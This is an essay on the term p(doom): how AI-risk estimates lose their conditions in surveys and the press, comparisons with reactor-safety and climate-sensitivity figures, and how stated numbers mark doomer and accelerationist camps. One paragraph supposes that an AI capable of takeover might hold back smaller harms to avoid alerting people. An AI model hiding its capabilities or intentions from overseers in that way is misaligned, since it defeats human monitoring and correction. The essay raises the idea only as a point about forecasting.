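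The footnotes preserve many of the conditions. Hinton's entry, for example, separates his independent impression from his all-things-considered estimate. But people who copy from such lists tend to take only the figures. The table in Shendruk's article gives a job description and a p(doom) for each of five well-known people, with no explanation of what any of them meant.

### "Half of AI researchers"

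A survey result can also lose its conditions as it is repeated. In their 2023 talk *The A.I. Dilemma*, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, said that half of AI researchers believed there was a 10% or greater chance that humans would go extinct because of an inability to control AI.

The claim came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey. AI Impacts contacted about 4,300 researchers, and 738 replied. The median answer to the question about human inability to control advanced AI was 10%, so at least half of those who answered it gave 10% or more. But only 162 people answered that question, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out soon after the talk. "Half of AI researchers" therefore meant about 81 people. The question also covered a permanent and severe loss of power, but Harris and Raskin mentioned only extinction.

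Someone who wanted to reassure people could have used the same survey to say that half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or less, since the median was 5% when respondents were asked about AI advances in general. That claim and Harris and Raskin's are both arithmetically sound. The larger 2023 survey gave some support to Harris and Raskin's version, because between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

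Harris and Raskin also wrote an article for *The New York Times* with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in which they asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it had put the chance of a crash at 10%. In September 2026 Axios used a similar image for Hubinger's post, with Boeing's head of safety announcing the risk before take-off. The comparison makes the size of the number vivid, but it also adds a deadline that the question behind the 2023 slogan didn't have, because a passenger will know within hours whether the plane has crashed.

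Press reports also dropped qualifications from the results of the 2023 survey. IT Brew (2024) opened with "Phew" and reported that experts gave "an average estimate of 5%" for extinction. The 5% was the median. The mean was about three times as high, and the question again covered more than extinction. The New York Post's *Could AI cause human extinction?* included the wider outcome, but its writer reported that 58% of the researchers believe "there is a 5% chance" of it. Those 58% had answered 5% or more, some of them much more, so leaving out "at least" made it seem that a majority agreed on one number when their estimates varied widely.

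### From a campaign list into an economic model

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, keeps its own list of p(doom) figures. Scribner's article links to it, and Yampolskiy cited it when he announced his estimate of 99.999999%. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner then used figures from the list in *The economics of p(doom)* (2026), a study of how much a society should spend to avoid an AI catastrophe. They treat the figures as illustrative scenarios and decline to predict which outcome will happen.

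That is a reasonable use, and one of their main conclusions hardly depends on whether the list's entries are too high. They find that even a small risk of extinction justifies large investments in AI safety. They also find that in some cases people would be better off not building the technology. That result, like a decision about a long halt, is much more sensitive to the number, and someone who enters 10% from a list may reach the opposite conclusion from someone who enters 50%.

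The decision also depends on what would happen if people built the technology, so it requires a probability conditional on their building it. Many of the figures in circulation instead include the chance that nobody does. A model of safety spending should start from the risk that would remain without the extra spending, but most people's estimates already allow for some effort to prevent disaster. Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance of takeover by systems that humans build, for example, would rise to about 50% with no such effort. An economist who used 15% as the starting risk would understate the value of safety work implied by Christiano's estimates.

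### Why the conditions fall away

Sociologists who study numbers have found the same thing in other fields. Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens's *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998) defines commensuration as turning different qualities into amounts of one common quantity, as a price does for a house and a holiday. It lets people compare things they could not otherwise compare, from a distance and without knowing much about either. But whatever the common quantity leaves out can come to seem irrelevant. Espeland studied a proposed dam in Arizona, where planners wanted to weigh a Yavapai community's land against other costs and benefits. The residents objected that their land was part of who they were and had no equivalent in money.

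Stating opinions about AI as P(doom) percentages makes them look like measurements of the same thing. Irving's views on superintelligence and Karnofsky's irritation with overconfident people have little in common, but once both are expressed as percentages, anyone can rank them.

James March and Herbert Simon described another part of the process, which they called "uncertainty absorption", in *Organizations* (1958), a study of companies and bureaucracies. When a clerk or engineer draws a conclusion from evidence and sends only the conclusion up the hierarchy, the people above cannot see how weak the evidence was. This gives the person who writes the summary a good deal of power, because the readers have nothing to check it against.

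Hubinger gave no reasoning for his number when he first posted it, and the BBC noted that he had not spelled out how AI might wipe people out. Reporters could repeat or omit the number, but they could not test it. Axios explained that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To most other people, 10% sounds like the result of a calculation. Gold (2026) similarly argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when journalists and others without technical training hear such a figure from Anthropic's head of alignment science, they assume it is an expert estimate backed by data.

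Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missiles, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), suggests that the people who trust such numbers most are likely to be those who are committed to a programme but don't produce its figures. The specialists who produced the accuracy figures for American missiles knew how many assumptions were in them. Outsiders who opposed the missile programmes or favoured other weapons also had strong doubts. The committed people in between were the most confident, so they sit in a dip on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work. MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

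The two ends of that graph are easy to find in the AI debate. Hinton, who has given estimates himself, calls such numbers wild guesses, and critics such as Gold and Shendruk think they have no evidence behind them. The middle is harder to identify. It presumably includes campaigners, politicians and journalists, who would repeat the figures with more confidence than the people who made them, and "half of AI researchers" fits that expectation. But Axios, which took the September warnings very seriously, told its readers they were "impossible to validate or appraise". Nobody seems to have measured how confidence in p(doom) varies with distance from the research, so the trough remains a plausible guess.

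### Reactor accidents and global warming

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, by a team under the MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. There had never been a deadly meltdown at an American power station, so the team traced chains of failures, such as a burst pipe followed by the loss of a pump, and multiplied the probabilities of the links, much as Carlsmith later did for AI. They put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

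The executive summary made the results easier to grasp by comparing them with more familiar risks. It put the chance that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people at roughly one in a million a year, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would. Supporters of nuclear power readily repeated that comparison. The comparison counted people who would die soon after the accident but left out those who would die of cancer years later, and the summary conveyed little of the uncertainty described in the full study.

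In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the margins of error. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it judged the summary to be a poor description of the study. In January 1979, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

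So a number can lose its conditions between the body of a report and its first few pages, before any journalist has seen it. In that case the remedy was a formal review, which had hundreds of pages of reasoning to examine. A reviewer could do the same for Carlsmith's estimate but would have almost nothing to examine for Hubinger's.

The same figures for climate sensitivity have meant different things at different times. Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average global temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 1979 a panel of scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney looked mainly at two climate models, which gave about 2°C and about 4°C. Allowing half a degree of error on each side, they estimated a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with 3°C as the most probable value.

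In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, gave the same range as Charney's panel had in 1979, 1.5°C to 4.5°C, but with a best guess of 2.5°C. It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013. The 2013 report gave the range a probability of at least 66%, but no best guess, because different kinds of evidence disagreed. This was a stronger claim about the same temperatures than Charney's panel had made, because the panel had called its 1.5°C margin a "probable error", which in statistics normally means a 50% chance of being within it.

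In *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998), Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued that the range, still unchanged at the time, had a social use. It gave climate modellers, other scientists and governments a fixed point to work around, even when they understood it differently. That doesn't mean the range was wrong. The IPCC's likely range in 2021, 2.5°C to 4°C, lies inside the one from 1979.

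Hinton's 10% to 20% may be turning into an anchor of this kind. In 2024 he gave it as his estimate after allowing for other people's views. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reported it as the chance of human extinction within three decades, and the two Axios articles that quoted it in September 2026 gave no time frame. Unlike climate sensitivity, the estimate has no growing body of measurements that could eventually correct it.

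### Putting the conditions back

Some critics would rather drop the numbers. Gold thinks researchers should explain how things could go wrong and "warn people without making up numbers". But this may lose information. Leong's headline gives a date but no number, so a reader cannot tell whether the researcher thought extinction had a 1% or a 90% chance. Some people with very high estimates also dislike the numbers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* (If Anyone Builds It), a companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, criticises people for "ghoulishly trading p(doom) numbers at parties" and doubts that the figures are anywhere close to reality. It still treats them as useful evidence of an emergency, since even 5% would be alarming.

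An easier fix is to write the estimate out as a sentence. Hubinger's would read, "In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, speaking for himself, put the chance that AI will kill every human by September 2036 at over 10%, and judged the risk from current models to be low." Most of that fits even in a headline, such as "Anthropic researcher puts risk of human extinction from AI by 2036 above 10%". Fortune (2026) fit his number, his deadline and the attribution to him into a single line. Editors of tables could add columns for the event, the deadline and the condition, and leave a cell empty when the speaker didn't specify one. The many empty cells would at least discourage readers from ranking the rows.

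Shared definitions can show how much people disagree, but they will not produce agreement, because some of the disagreement is real and definitions do not supply the evidence to settle it. Shendruk describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2022, in which 169 experts and forecasters answered the same question about AI causing extinction by 2100. In nearly every group, the answers ran from 0% to about 75%.

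*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose work on forecasting tournaments led to the idea of superforecasters. Tetlock usually ties a forecast to something measurable, sets a deadline and waits. This can't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check the result, but forecasts of smaller disasters might be possible to check. In AIRO, AI systems forecast how likely AI is to cause disasters of various sizes, from the loss of £1 billion or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

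Once the event and the deadline are stated, we can compare these forecasts with Hubinger's estimate. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it has also killed a billion people by 2050, so the first outcome cannot be more likely than the second. Yet Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 above 10%, while the AI forecasters put the chance that it kills a billion people by 2050 below 5%. Differences in definition or deadline cannot reconcile these estimates, so they conflict unless one side is assuming a condition it has not stated.

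The AI forecasters could still be the ones who are wrong. The smaller disasters in AIRO will test them, but rare ones will do so slowly. If they gave a 50% chance each year to a loss of £1 billion caused by AI, and ten years passed without one, the forecasts would look very bad, because the chance of that is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If they gave 5% a year to an accident that kills a thousand people, ten years without one would prove little, because there would be about a 60% chance of that even if the forecasts were right. Somebody also has to decide whether AI caused the harm when, for instance, a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack. And AI forecasters learn from what people have written, so they may partly be repeating human estimates that have already lost their conditions.

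A good record on small disasters would not necessarily carry over to the largest one. Small and large earthquakes come from similar processes, so counting the small ones helps seismologists estimate how often large ones occur. But an AI takeover might be nothing like a scaled-up accident. A system capable of it might avoid causing smaller harms first because they would alert people. If so, a long period without such harms would not mean the risk was low.

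Harford adds that even an accurate forecast may not be enough to act on. He retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered what kinds of machine would supply it. Even if their forecast had been exactly right, the company could still have been unprepared for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government with a perfect estimate of the deaths AI will cause by 2050 might not know whether to prepare for an engineered virus or a failed power grid.

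## How stating a number signals membership

When someone says "my p(doom) is 60%," the fact that they have a number ready suggests that they have spent time among people who express their beliefs as probabilities. The size of the number suggests which side they take in the argument over AI. The speaker may not intend either signal.

The side a person takes on AI risk doesn't always indicate how familiar they are with the AI safety community. Someone who fears AI but has never thought of a percentage has a side without showing any familiarity with the community. An opponent of the community who answers "zero" without asking what the question means shows a lot of familiarity with it.

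### A question for parties

In *The New Yorker* in March 2024, the reporter Andrew Marantz described dinners he attended in Berkeley at the home of Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, where people worried about AI met to argue about it. At gatherings like these, he wrote, guests might open a conversation with "What's your p(doom)?" or "What are your timelines?", meaning how soon they expected AI to reach various milestones. One evening a cryptographer named Paul Crowley put his p(doom) well above 80%. The others were wary of committing themselves and deferred to Grace, who said she was too uncertain to give a range narrower than 10% to 90%.

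Levin, an executive at an AI start-up, gives a similar account in *The doom scale* of a party at a San Francisco mansion whose ten residents all worked in technology. People there brought up p(doom) as casually as the weather. A product manager called Diana gave hers as 35, then quoted the figures of Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Levin eventually offered "maybe twenty" and called it relatively low. But 20% was four times the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers, so the side a number suggests depends on the group hearing it.

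Levin also writes that people with high numbers are certain the world will end within a decade. But Diana reported that a researcher called Kevin put the risk at about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that it won't. Levin's description fits the camp associated with high numbers better than it fits Kevin's estimate.

People can state a number without believing it, and listeners sometimes doubt that the speaker means it. Diana doubted Kevin because he had just bought a Tesla, although someone who expects the world to end might also want to enjoy a new car. Marantz heard a starker case from the physicist Michael Nielsen, who had met a senior person at an AI company with a p(doom) of 50%. When Nielsen asked how anyone who believed that could go on building the technology, the person answered, "In the meantime, I get to have a nice house and car." Other people in the same circles had given away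 their savings because they expected money to become useless or everyone to die, which is much better evidence of belief than a percentage.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist who has put his own p(doom) at 5% to 15%, wrote about the term in *The New York Times* in December 2023. He treated its use partly as a social signal, a way to show that one belongs to a group that has thought seriously about the risks of AI. Around the same time, Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, asked each guest at a Senate forum for a p(doom). Giving a number there was a weaker sign of belonging, because Schumer had raised the subject.

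The first signal, knowing the term, also fades as more people learn it, and is probably much weaker now than it was in 2009. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its new record label p(doom) Records. By September 2026, according to Axios, millions of people had discovered within a week that AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of extinction.

Liron Shapira built his interview show, Doom Debates, around the question "What's your p(doom)?", which is both its tagline and a regular segment. Several entries in the table of 39 estimates come from its episodes. Shapira titled the episode with the streamer known as Destiny "Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End", presenting the change in his estimate as the episode's outcome.

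Academic research gives some reason to expect such a custom. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied its online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A summary of the project by CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, describes a culture that fuses members' moral convictions with their claims to knowledge. If forecasting is one way a community produces knowledge, a newcomer who can state a probability has learned part of its method.

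*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed's findings to identify close-knit networks and shared jargon as sources of the community's influence. It also notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its members risk all thinking alike. People who rely on reputation need quick ways to place a stranger, and asking for a p(doom) is one. This supports the idea that having a number signals familiarity with the community, but it doesn't show how accurately people can tell which side someone is on from how high or low the number is.

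### How much a number gives away

A worked example with invented figures shows how strong the signal could be. Suppose that 40% of the people in one camp will state a p(doom) of 50% or more, and only 2% of the people in another camp will. A listener meets a stranger who is equally likely to belong to either camp, and the stranger says "50%". By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

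P(first camp | statement) = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.95

An extreme number separates the groups better than a moderate one. Stating the extreme number is twenty times as common in the first camp as in the second, so hearing it turns even odds that the speaker belongs to the first camp into odds of 20 to 1. At the imaginary conference described earlier, members of safety groups were only three times as likely as other people to give a number above 10%.

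The result also depends on how common each camp is. If only one person in twenty belongs to the first camp, the same statement makes membership only about 51% likely. The listener learns even less from not hearing a high number, because 60% of the first camp would give a lower figure or none. A starting chance of 50% would fall only to 38%.

Nobody seems to have measured the real percentages. Researchers could survey both camps, or show people profiles that differ only in p(doom) and ask what they infer. Existing surveys suggest that a p(doom) of 10% is a weak sign of membership in the AI safety community. More than a third of the AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave at least that much, and most of them were surely not members.

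A listener may learn someone's camp from a stated number and still learn almost nothing new about AI. Suppose the listener already knows the speaker's camp and thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous. If 40% of the camp would say "50% or more" in a world where AI is very dangerous, and 36% would say it in a world where AI is fairly safe, hearing it should raise the listener's estimate to only 11%. If just 4% would say it in the safer world, hearing it should raise the estimate to 53%. The size of the update depends on how closely the speaker's number would follow the facts, which the listener can't tell from the speaker's camp alone.

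Stating only a bottom-line number can also leave out the most useful thing a person knows. A LessWrong essay against the term "p(doom)" describes a hypothetical man called Gloomer, whose gloomy temperament leads him to start with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. He then studies a promising safety technique and moves to 9 to 1. When asked for his p(doom), he says 90%, and listeners conclude that he is a doomer. They would have heard about the evidence that raised his estimate of the odds of survival elevenfold if they had asked what changed his mind.

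### Numbers near zero

Low estimates are signals too. Yann LeCun's comparison of AI risk to a deadly asteroid strike, taken literally, is a much stronger claim than his figure of under 0.01%. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century, a hundredth of LeCun's limit. LeCun was probably not making that calculation. Asteroids are a standard example of a danger that sensible people don't worry about, and the comparison puts AI in the same category.

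Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, used the same comparison for the opposite purpose. He told Marantz that he had long thought AI catastrophe about as likely as an asteroid strike. After ChatGPT came out, he began to wonder what it would mean if the asteroid had a 10% chance of hitting.

The software engineer Grady Booch equated his p(doom) with the probability that all the oxygen in his room would move into a corner and suffocate him. For an ordinary room, that probability has more than 10²⁶ zeros after the decimal point. No argument about AI could justify such precision, so Booch's answer makes more sense as a way of calling the question silly than as an estimate.

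Marc Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, added "E/acc", for effective accelerationism, and "p(Doom) = 0" to his profile on X. If the zero is a probability, he would have to keep it whatever AI systems did, because Bayes' rule multiplies a person's prior odds by the strength of the new evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. But it works very well as a badge, because he put it beside the name of a movement, in a space where people say who they are, and used the safety community's own notation.

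Extremely high numbers raise the same difficulty. Someone who starts from Roman Yampolskiy's 99.999999% would need evidence favoring survival by about 100 million to one to reach an even chance of survival. Evidence could in principle change this estimate, unlike an estimate of zero, but few people will ever meet evidence that strong on any subject.

Refusing to give a number is much harder to interpret. Nathan Lambert won't give one because he considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. Yudkowsky expects extinction if development continues, but he also dislikes the question. Isaac King, mentioned earlier as a critic of the term, says that accelerationists he argued with online often dismissed any such number as made up. A refusal alone doesn't show which of these views someone holds.

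### The dispute over the term

In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (January 2024), King called the term a shibboleth, a word that reveals which group its user belongs to, and said it made the AI safety community easy to mock. He argued that most people never use explicit probabilities, so when they hear a strange claim expressed in a strange way, they can dismiss both at once. He also thought that people who used a high p(doom) to fit in would find it harder to discuss the actual probability honestly. King described all this as speculation informed by many arguments on Twitter.

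Mockery of p(doom) is easy to find. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls it a "pseudo-scientific" way to express the strength of a belief. The article soon turns to the people who use it, and introduces Yudkowsky as a combative autodidact who writes Harry Potter fan fiction. This associates the notation with eccentricity, as King feared.

In September 2026, outsiders interpreted Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% differently. Axios reports that many people saw it as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because his employer, Anthropic, was weeks from selling shares to the public.

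A commenter on King's essay objected that believing AI may well kill everyone marks a person out far more than any abbreviation does, and that dropping the term would not hide the belief. King answered that people react more to short phrases than to ideas. Many people, for instance, reject the label "effective altruist" but still try to give to the charities that do the most good, which is the movement's central aim. Both could be right, since a plainer phrase can make people more willing to listen, even though they will soon find out what the speaker thinks.

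King recommended that people speaking to the public use ordinary language, such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." Two and a half years later, Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation post accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". This is encouraging for King's advice but a poor test of it, because Coxon was also giving up a job at one of those companies, and the story grew much bigger when Hubinger supported him with a number. Hubinger did not use the term p(doom), however, and the public seems able to take an interest in a percentage when it is stated in a plain sentence.

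Yudkowsky's objection has more to do with reasoning than with public relations. In a 2008 essay he advised against turning a vague feeling into something that looks like a calculated probability, and wrote that "numbers should come from numbers". He has since said that forcing an intuition into numerical form may damage the thinking behind it. Other people have supplied figures for him anyway. Diana quoted 95 at Levin's party, and Marantz's article gave 99%. Many people also assume that he invented the term.

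Defenders of asking people for their p(doom) say it is a fast way to find out which conversation to have. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes asking people who work at leading AI companies. An answer under 1% suggests the person needs to hear the basic arguments, while someone who says 80% already accepts them and can discuss what a person in their position ought to do.

A survey of AI experts by Severin Field provides some support for this. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an earlier version of Growiec and Prettner's study, reports Field's finding that experts disagree about p(doom) partly because some have had more exposure than others to the main safety arguments. But people who are already worried may be more likely to seek out those arguments. The defender also says that a person who answers under 1% may be "dumb in some ways". This turns a question about AI into a test of the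 person answering, so somebody with good reasons for saying 0.5% would start the conversation at a disadvantage.

Shapira makes the more modest claim that asking for a p(doom) may yield only about one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss, but that the bit is very useful. He says more than a third of his guests either reject the question or answer outside the range of 10% to 90%. If exactly a third do, learning whether a guest falls inside the range gives 0.92 bits, so his estimate is about right. His example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, whose p(doom) was above 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, whose p(doom) was below 0.1%. Shapira thinks those two numbers explained most of their disagreement about policy.

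Another defence of stating a number is that listeners learn something from it, at least about what the speaker believes. People who work on AI safety are often cheerful, and a visitor may conclude that they expect things to go well. Asked in general terms, they may call the risk "high", but a climate scientist would say the same of global warming. A percentage shows that some of them think they and their children will probably be killed.

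Defenders also argue that 50% is alarming whatever the speaker means by doom, since extinction, an AI takeover and the permanent loss of humanity's prospects would all be terrible. But a 50% estimate can be compatible with a low overall risk if it is conditional, like Geoffrey Irving's, which applies only if someone creates superintelligence. A listener can learn about such a condition by asking one follow-up question, and defenders mostly want the number as a way to start a conversation.

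### Asking for a policy instead

Yudkowsky has proposed that people drop p(doom) and ask each other for the minimum policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. They would learn much from the answers that they can't learn from a percentage. Ana and Ben, the imaginary pair from earlier, disagreed about politics but not about the technology, and they would have found this out quickly by discussing policies. A supporter of the idea recalls getting nowhere in an argument about the value of free speech until he suggested some specific rules for social media and found that he and his opponent agreed.

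But the question is hard to answer. Commenters on LessWrong asked whose policy it referred to, since a treaty, a national law and a company's decision are very different. They also pointed out that several measures might be enough together even if none would be enough alone. One commenter compared the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next fifty years.

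No policy reduces the risk to exactly zero, so the answer also depends on how low the risk must be to count as "prevented". Ana and Ben put the risk at 40% in a race, 15% under safety rules and 2% under a halt. If "prevent" means bringing the risk below 50%, they need no policy. If it means below 20%, they need the safety rules, and if it means below 5%, they need the halt. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore name different policies because one tolerates more risk.

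Stating a preferred policy instead of a number would still signal membership. Somebody who answers "ban superintelligence" reveals a side about as clearly as somebody who says 90%. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed such a ban by September 2026, so a listener might also guess the speaker's party from that answer. Policies are worth discussing because people can bargain over them, but a listener still needs some idea of how likely the speaker thinks catastrophe is under each one.

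Another suggestion is that people keep stating numbers but give two: the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence soon with present methods, and the overall chance. This separates their views of the technology from their views of politics. A sceptical commenter replied that the methods will have changed by the time anyone builds superintelligence, and predicted that people would keep quoting the first number as if it were the second.

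## How people with similar estimates become named camps

In an experiment published in 1971, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and three colleagues asked schoolboys in Bristol, aged 14 and 15, to guess how many dots had flashed on a screen. The researchers told each boy that he was in the group that guessed too high or the group that guessed too low, although they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy then sat alone and divided small sums of money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. Most gave more to members of their own group.

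Later researchers suggested that each boy favoured his group because he expected its members to favour him in return. Either way, the boys took sides with very little prompting. Their groups had to last only as long as the experiment, whereas a camp in the AI debate has to hold together for years among people who are free to leave.

### From a shared opinion to a group

Tajfel and his colleague John Turner built social identity theory on results like these. In their 1979 account, people sort themselves and others into categories, come to identify with their own category, and compare it favourably with the rest. They care about the comparison because some of their self-esteem depends on it.

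People with similar p(doom)s must first notice that they are similar. Turner and colleagues proposed a rule for this in self-categorisation theory, which they set out in *Rediscovering the Social Group* (1987). People are more likely to see a set of individuals as a group when those individuals differ less from one another than from everyone else present. Suppose Ines says 10% and Tom says 30%. At a workshop where the other two people say 90% and 95%, Ines and Tom are 20 points apart but 72.5 points, on average, from the others. The second gap is 3.6 times the first. In an office where the others say 0% and 1%, the average gap is only 19.5 points, so the ratio is about 1. Ines and Tom should therefore feel much more like allies at the workshop. (Real people may not compare percentage points, and Ines might feel that 0% is further from her 10% than Tom's 30% is.)

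Talking can strengthen people's sense of belonging to a group. In three online experiments about the war in Ukraine, with 3,087 participants, people identified more strongly with a group as they discovered more opinions they shared with it.

Then somebody, possibly an outsider, gives these people a name. A name from outsiders is not enough to make a group, but Tajfel and Turner thought that a definition other people agree on can eventually become "one of the powerful causal factors for a group's self-definition". People who keep hearing the same insult, for instance, have a reason to stand up for one another. A rival group gives them somebody to compare themselves with. Finally, members start to see themselves as typical of the group and adopt its usual views. Somebody who joined because of a 30% estimate may end up defending the group's position on open-source software.

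*Collective Action as the Material Expression of Opinion-Based Group Membership* (McGarty, Bliuc and colleagues, 2009) argues that psychologists had often confused opinion-based groups with social categories such as gender or occupation. Protesters against the 2003 invasion of Iraq shared an opinion but no party, religion or ethnicity. Dutch farmers shared an occupation, but how strongly they identified with other farmers was only weakly related to whether they intended to join farmers' protests.

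Identifying with people who share an opinion seems to be a better guide to what somebody will do. Bliuc, McGarty and colleagues (2006), in *Opinion-based group membership as a predictor of commitment to political action*, found that it strongly predicted political intentions in two studies, one in Romania and one in Australia, each with 101 people. Monik (2025), in *Znaczenie tożsamości społecznej w grupach opartych na wspólnych opiniach w kształtowaniu postaw*, a doctoral thesis from Poland, combined 45 studies and found a medium-sized link between identifying with an opinion-based group and taking its side, but the link was weaker for what people did than for what they said they would do.

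McGarty and colleagues note that most people in mass movements would reject the word "activist" and think of themselves as supporters of a cause. Similarly, someone may feel they belong among people who fear AI catastrophe and still resent being called a doomer.

### Leave and Remain

The best evidence that an opinion can become a lasting identity comes from Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. During the general election a year earlier, fewer than 10% of people named the EU as one of the two most important issues facing the country. The names of the two sides dated only from September 2015, when the Electoral Commission decided that voters would understand the question better if the answers were "Remain" and "Leave" instead of "Yes" and "No".

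In *Divided by the Vote* (2020), Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley used nine waves of the British Election Study, each with about 30,000 people, and several smaller surveys and experiments. They asked people whether they thought of themselves as Leavers, Remainers or neither. Those who chose a side said how far they agreed with five statements, including that criticism of their side felt like a personal insult and that they said "we" when they talked about it. The researchers asked the same questions about political parties.

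| | Party identity | Brexit identity |
|---|---|---|
| People who had one, September 2017 | 74% | 75% |
| Average attachment, from 1 to 5, late 2017 | Conservative 2.9, Labour 3.0 | Leaver 3.4, Remainer 3.4 |
| People with the same identity in June 2017 as in July 2016 | 81% | 87% |
| Happy for their child to marry someone from the other side, late 2017 | Conservative 25%, Labour 16% | Leaver 36%, Remainer 23% |

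The Leaver and Remainer identities were as common as party identities and at least as strong, and they cut across the parties. Only 35% of Leavers were Conservatives, and only 36% of Remainers were Labour supporters. On a scale from 1 to 5, Remainers gave their own side an average of 3.9 for being intelligent, open-minded and honest, and gave Leavers 2.4. Leavers rated the economy's performance in 2017 about 0.7 points higher than Remainers did on a five-point scale, after the researchers allowed for party. In one experiment, about 1,600 people chose between imaginary candidates to run the BBC, and a candidate's side in the referendum mattered about as much as the candidate's party.

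Ten years after the Brexit vote, two thirds of people still say they feel like a Leaver or a Remainer, according to *How Brexit remade Britain's political identities* (2026), an LSE interview with Hobolt.

The surveys started two months before the Brexit referendum, when about three quarters of people already leaned towards a side, so they did not record anyone acquiring an identity. Evidence from earlier years is rougher. In 2005, 15% of people in a survey accepted the description "Euro-sceptic" when offered it, and only a fifth of those felt they had a lot more in common with other Eurosceptics. Leavers tended to be older and to have fewer qualifications, so the referendum probably gave names to a division that already existed.

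Hobolt thinks an issue produces identities like these only if it is both prominent and divisive, people have to take a side, and the existing parties don't absorb the dispute. AI catastrophe meets these conditions only partly. It became far more prominent in September 2026, but there is no referendum on it, and most people don't have to take a side. People who work on AI have to do so more often, because they must decide whether to sign open letters and accept jobs. As for parties, *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) found people on both the left and the right who took the danger of uncontrollable AI seriously, and people on both who did not, though party politics could change that. If Hobolt is right, strong camps should form among people who work on AI well before they form among the public.

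### Where the labels came from

In the 2000s, before the current argument about AI, "doomer" meant someone who expected dwindling oil supplies to bring down industrial civilisation. In 2018, anonymous users of the forum 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon of a depressed young man with a cigarette. The word spread in arguments about AI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but it is unclear who first used it that way. People with high estimates seldom choose it for themselves, and it sounds like "boomer", which younger people use to dismiss their elders.

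"Accelerationism" also began as a criticism. The British theorist Benjamin Noys popularised the term in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) to attack thinkers who wanted to push capitalism to its extremes. Within three years Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who liked the idea, had put the word in the title of a manifesto.

Members of the "effective accelerationism" movement, or e/acc, chose its name themselves. A few pseudonymous Twitter users, including one who called himself Beff Jezos, launched the movement in 2022. The name is a joke about effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Almost from the start, supporters have put "e/acc" beside their names online and called their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, or "doomers",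 a name that most of them did not want.

Newspapers and magazines paired the labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. Prospect, a British magazine, described the crisis as an apparent clash between doomers on the board and accelerationists, and defined doomers as people who believe that AI could destroy humanity. But Altman fits that definition himself, since six months earlier he had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The board's stated reason for dismissing him was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, a complaint about his honesty rather than his p(doom). Politicians and campaign groups later took up the labels too.

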